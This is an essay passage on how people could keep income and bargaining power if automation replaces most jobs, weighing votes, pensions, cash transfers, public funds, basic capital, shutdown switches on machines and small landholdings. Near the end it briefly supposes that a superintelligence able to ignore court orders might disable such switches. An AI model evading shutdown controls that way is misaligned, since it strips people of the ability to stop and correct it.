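Fear of revolution can't explain every extension of the vote. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without facing a women's revolution. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued that many members of Britain's elite wanted a wider electorate so that politicians would spend less on favours and more on public goods such as sewers.

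In Britain, people who received poor relief could not vote in parliamentary elections until 1918. If most people lived on transfers, their opponents might again treat dependence on public money as a reason to take away the vote. But no established democracy has taken the vote away from its pensioners, so people can keep a right after the conditions under which they won it have changed.

### Pensioners, disabled people and the unemployed

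Rich countries already spend a lot on people who produce little for employers. Public pensions cost about 8 percent of GDP in the average OECD country and about 16 percent in Italy. Trammell and Ho cite this spending as a reason to doubt that people must be useful to receive support. They write that no law of nature prevents transfers to unproductive people from continuing indefinitely.

A tax system may be able to sustain itself. If one rich person stops paying, courts funded by the others' taxes force that person to pay. Each keeps paying partly because the courts would force them to if they stopped. Such a system could in principle survive among machine owners even if nobody else had any power, but it could also collapse if enough owners decided together to stop paying.

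Pensioners have advantages that people who lose their jobs to automation might lack. Working people expect to grow old, and many have parents they would otherwise have to support. Pensioners have usually paid into the system, and they vote in large numbers. Support for disabled people is also partly insurance, since anyone could have an accident.

In the United States, healthy adults without work get much less public support than retired people. The average retired worker received about $2,000 a month from Social Security in 2025. An unemployed adult without children whose unemployment insurance has run out can get just under $300 a month in food assistance, usually for no more than three months in three years unless they work or train for 20 hours a week. In surveys from 23 European countries that Wim van Oorschot analysed in 2006, people said they were most concerned about the living conditions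 of the old, followed by sick and disabled people, then unemployed people, and finally immigrants.

These differences suggest that self-interest and ideas about who deserves help both matter a good deal, but they don't explain everything. No voter expects to be born with a severe disability, yet rich countries support people who were. But this support is relatively cheap because most other people work.

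Mass unemployment could make voters more generous, because far more of them would need help and fewer would blame the unemployed. If 90 people in 100 lived on transfers and 10 owned the machines, the 90 could outvote the owners. Peter Lindert's historical figures fit this reasoning. In a typical country among those now rich, government spending on social transfers rose from less than 1 percent of national income in 1910 to over 10 percent by 1960, after most adults had gained the vote. Incomes and life expectancy rose too, so the vote was probably only one of the causes.

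But the majority would have to rely on the vote alone. Today's voters can also strike, refuse to serve in the army or withhold their taxes, which gives governments more reason to respect elections. Existing welfare states all depend on a large working population, so their record is good evidence that societies will support a minority who can't earn, but weak evidence about a society where hardly anyone can.

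### Which arrangements would hold up best

If voters keep control of the government, cash is the simplest solution. It lets people decide what they need, and a negative income tax can begin while most people still have jobs. A work requirement would add little. Korinek and Lockwood cite a finding that tying payments to work makes sense in such an economy only if work has benefits that people overlook, such as daily structure or a more stable society.

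If the government stays honest but becomes less generous, people are safer with a share of the capital than with a government payment. Alaska's constitution has protected the state's fund for fifty years, while politicians have repeatedly cut the dividend. A constitutional right to both the capital and a fixed part of its income would be stronger than a payment or a fund alone, but it would leave the government less money in an emergency such as a war.

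A public fund large enough to support everyone would own much of the economy, giving whoever ran it enormous power over companies and the people who depended on them. Basic capital spreads that power out. It would probably need limits on selling and borrowing, or people could end up like the Russians who sold their vouchers. These limits would reduce people's freedom, but no more than existing rules that stop Americans from borrowing against their future Social Security payments. The state would also have to keep giving shares to new generations, because a single distribution would not help children born later into families that had lost their shares.

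A fund or a share certificate is of little use if the government or the machines stop respecting property. Trammell and Ho consider the extreme case, in which every citizen owns some important equipment and has a device that can shut it down or even destroy it. People could then stop production as striking workers do, so anyone who wanted the machines to keep running would have to keep paying dividends.

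Trammell and Ho offer the idea as an illustration of direct control, and acknowledge immense risks if it is done badly. A hostile government that broke into the devices could halt a country's power supply. Even without an attack, a small group with switches for power stations could do far more harm than one with switches for toy factories. People who shut down the machines would also need stored food, because they would cut off their own income and possibly everyone's supplies.

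The switches would become less effective if new machines lacked them. In an economy growing by 15 percent a year, citizens who controlled all the equipment at the start would control only half of it after five years. The law would have to require switches on new equipment, and someone would have to check them. A superintelligence that could ignore a court order might also be able to disable the switches, so they look more useful against human owners, or against AI systems that still depend on human-run infrastructure.

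Land and simple equipment would give people a more modest kind of control. Trammell and Ho mention family farms as something people could buy with a basic income. A household with its own plot, solar panels and a few robots could produce some of what it needs even if payments stopped. Small plots would use land less efficiently than larger farms, many people don't want to farm, and the property would still need protection from theft. But rulers who wanted to starve people would have to seize millions of separate plots, which is harder than cancelling a payment.

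People will have the most bargaining power while their work still matters, so arrangements that transfer ownership are likely to be easiest to win before most people need them, though they can seem unnecessary then. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes a survey of public support for 79 policies, including AI taxes, wage insurance and a national wealth fund. CSAIP warns that some of the policies large enough for the problem will struggle to win public support.
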